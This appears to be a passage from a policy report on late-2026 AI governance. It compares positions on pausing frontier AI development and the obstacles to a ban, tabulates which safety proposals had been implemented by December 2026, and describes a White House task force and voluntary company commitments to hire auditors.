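Lifland takes a position between Amodei's and Miotti's. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. It therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

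A ban has practical problems that these plans share to some degree. A national ban would not stop developers abroad, and an international one would need inspections that governments are not yet ready to carry out. Legislators would also have to define when a training run becomes illegal. Because nobody can test a superintelligence before it exists, they would probably need limits on computing power or particular abilities, and people who could measure them. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for tools of this kind, and supporters of a ban have as much reason to want them as supporters of a brief pause. These problems are a reason to start building the tools now, but they do not settle whether a ban would be right once the tools exist.

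### What had been carried out by December 2026

By early December the companies had turned few of these proposals into practice, and governments had adopted almost none as law.

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Voluntary review before release | A June order provides for it, without power to block a model |
| Hassabis's standards body | Not yet operating; he had hoped for the end of the year |
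| International tools for pacing AI | Not ready; the US and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents |
| White House commitment | Signed, with the first deadlines on 31 December |
| Amodei's legislation | Not passed |
| Anthropic's training delay | Under way until January |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | Promised as an experiment |
| Prohibition of superintelligence | Not passed |

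The White House commitment has made the most visible progress. A government task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force ordered a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force is also building a system for companies to report incidents, but did not discuss new rules at its first meeting.

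The six companies' original commitment had no dates, but in early December they agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim for a board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that these commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

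Hiring the auditors first gives them time to prepare, which the European Union failed to give its standards bodies. But the task force's 120 days end on 12 February, less than two weeks after the standards are due, so its members may have to decide whether voluntary controls are enough before anyone has finished an audit.
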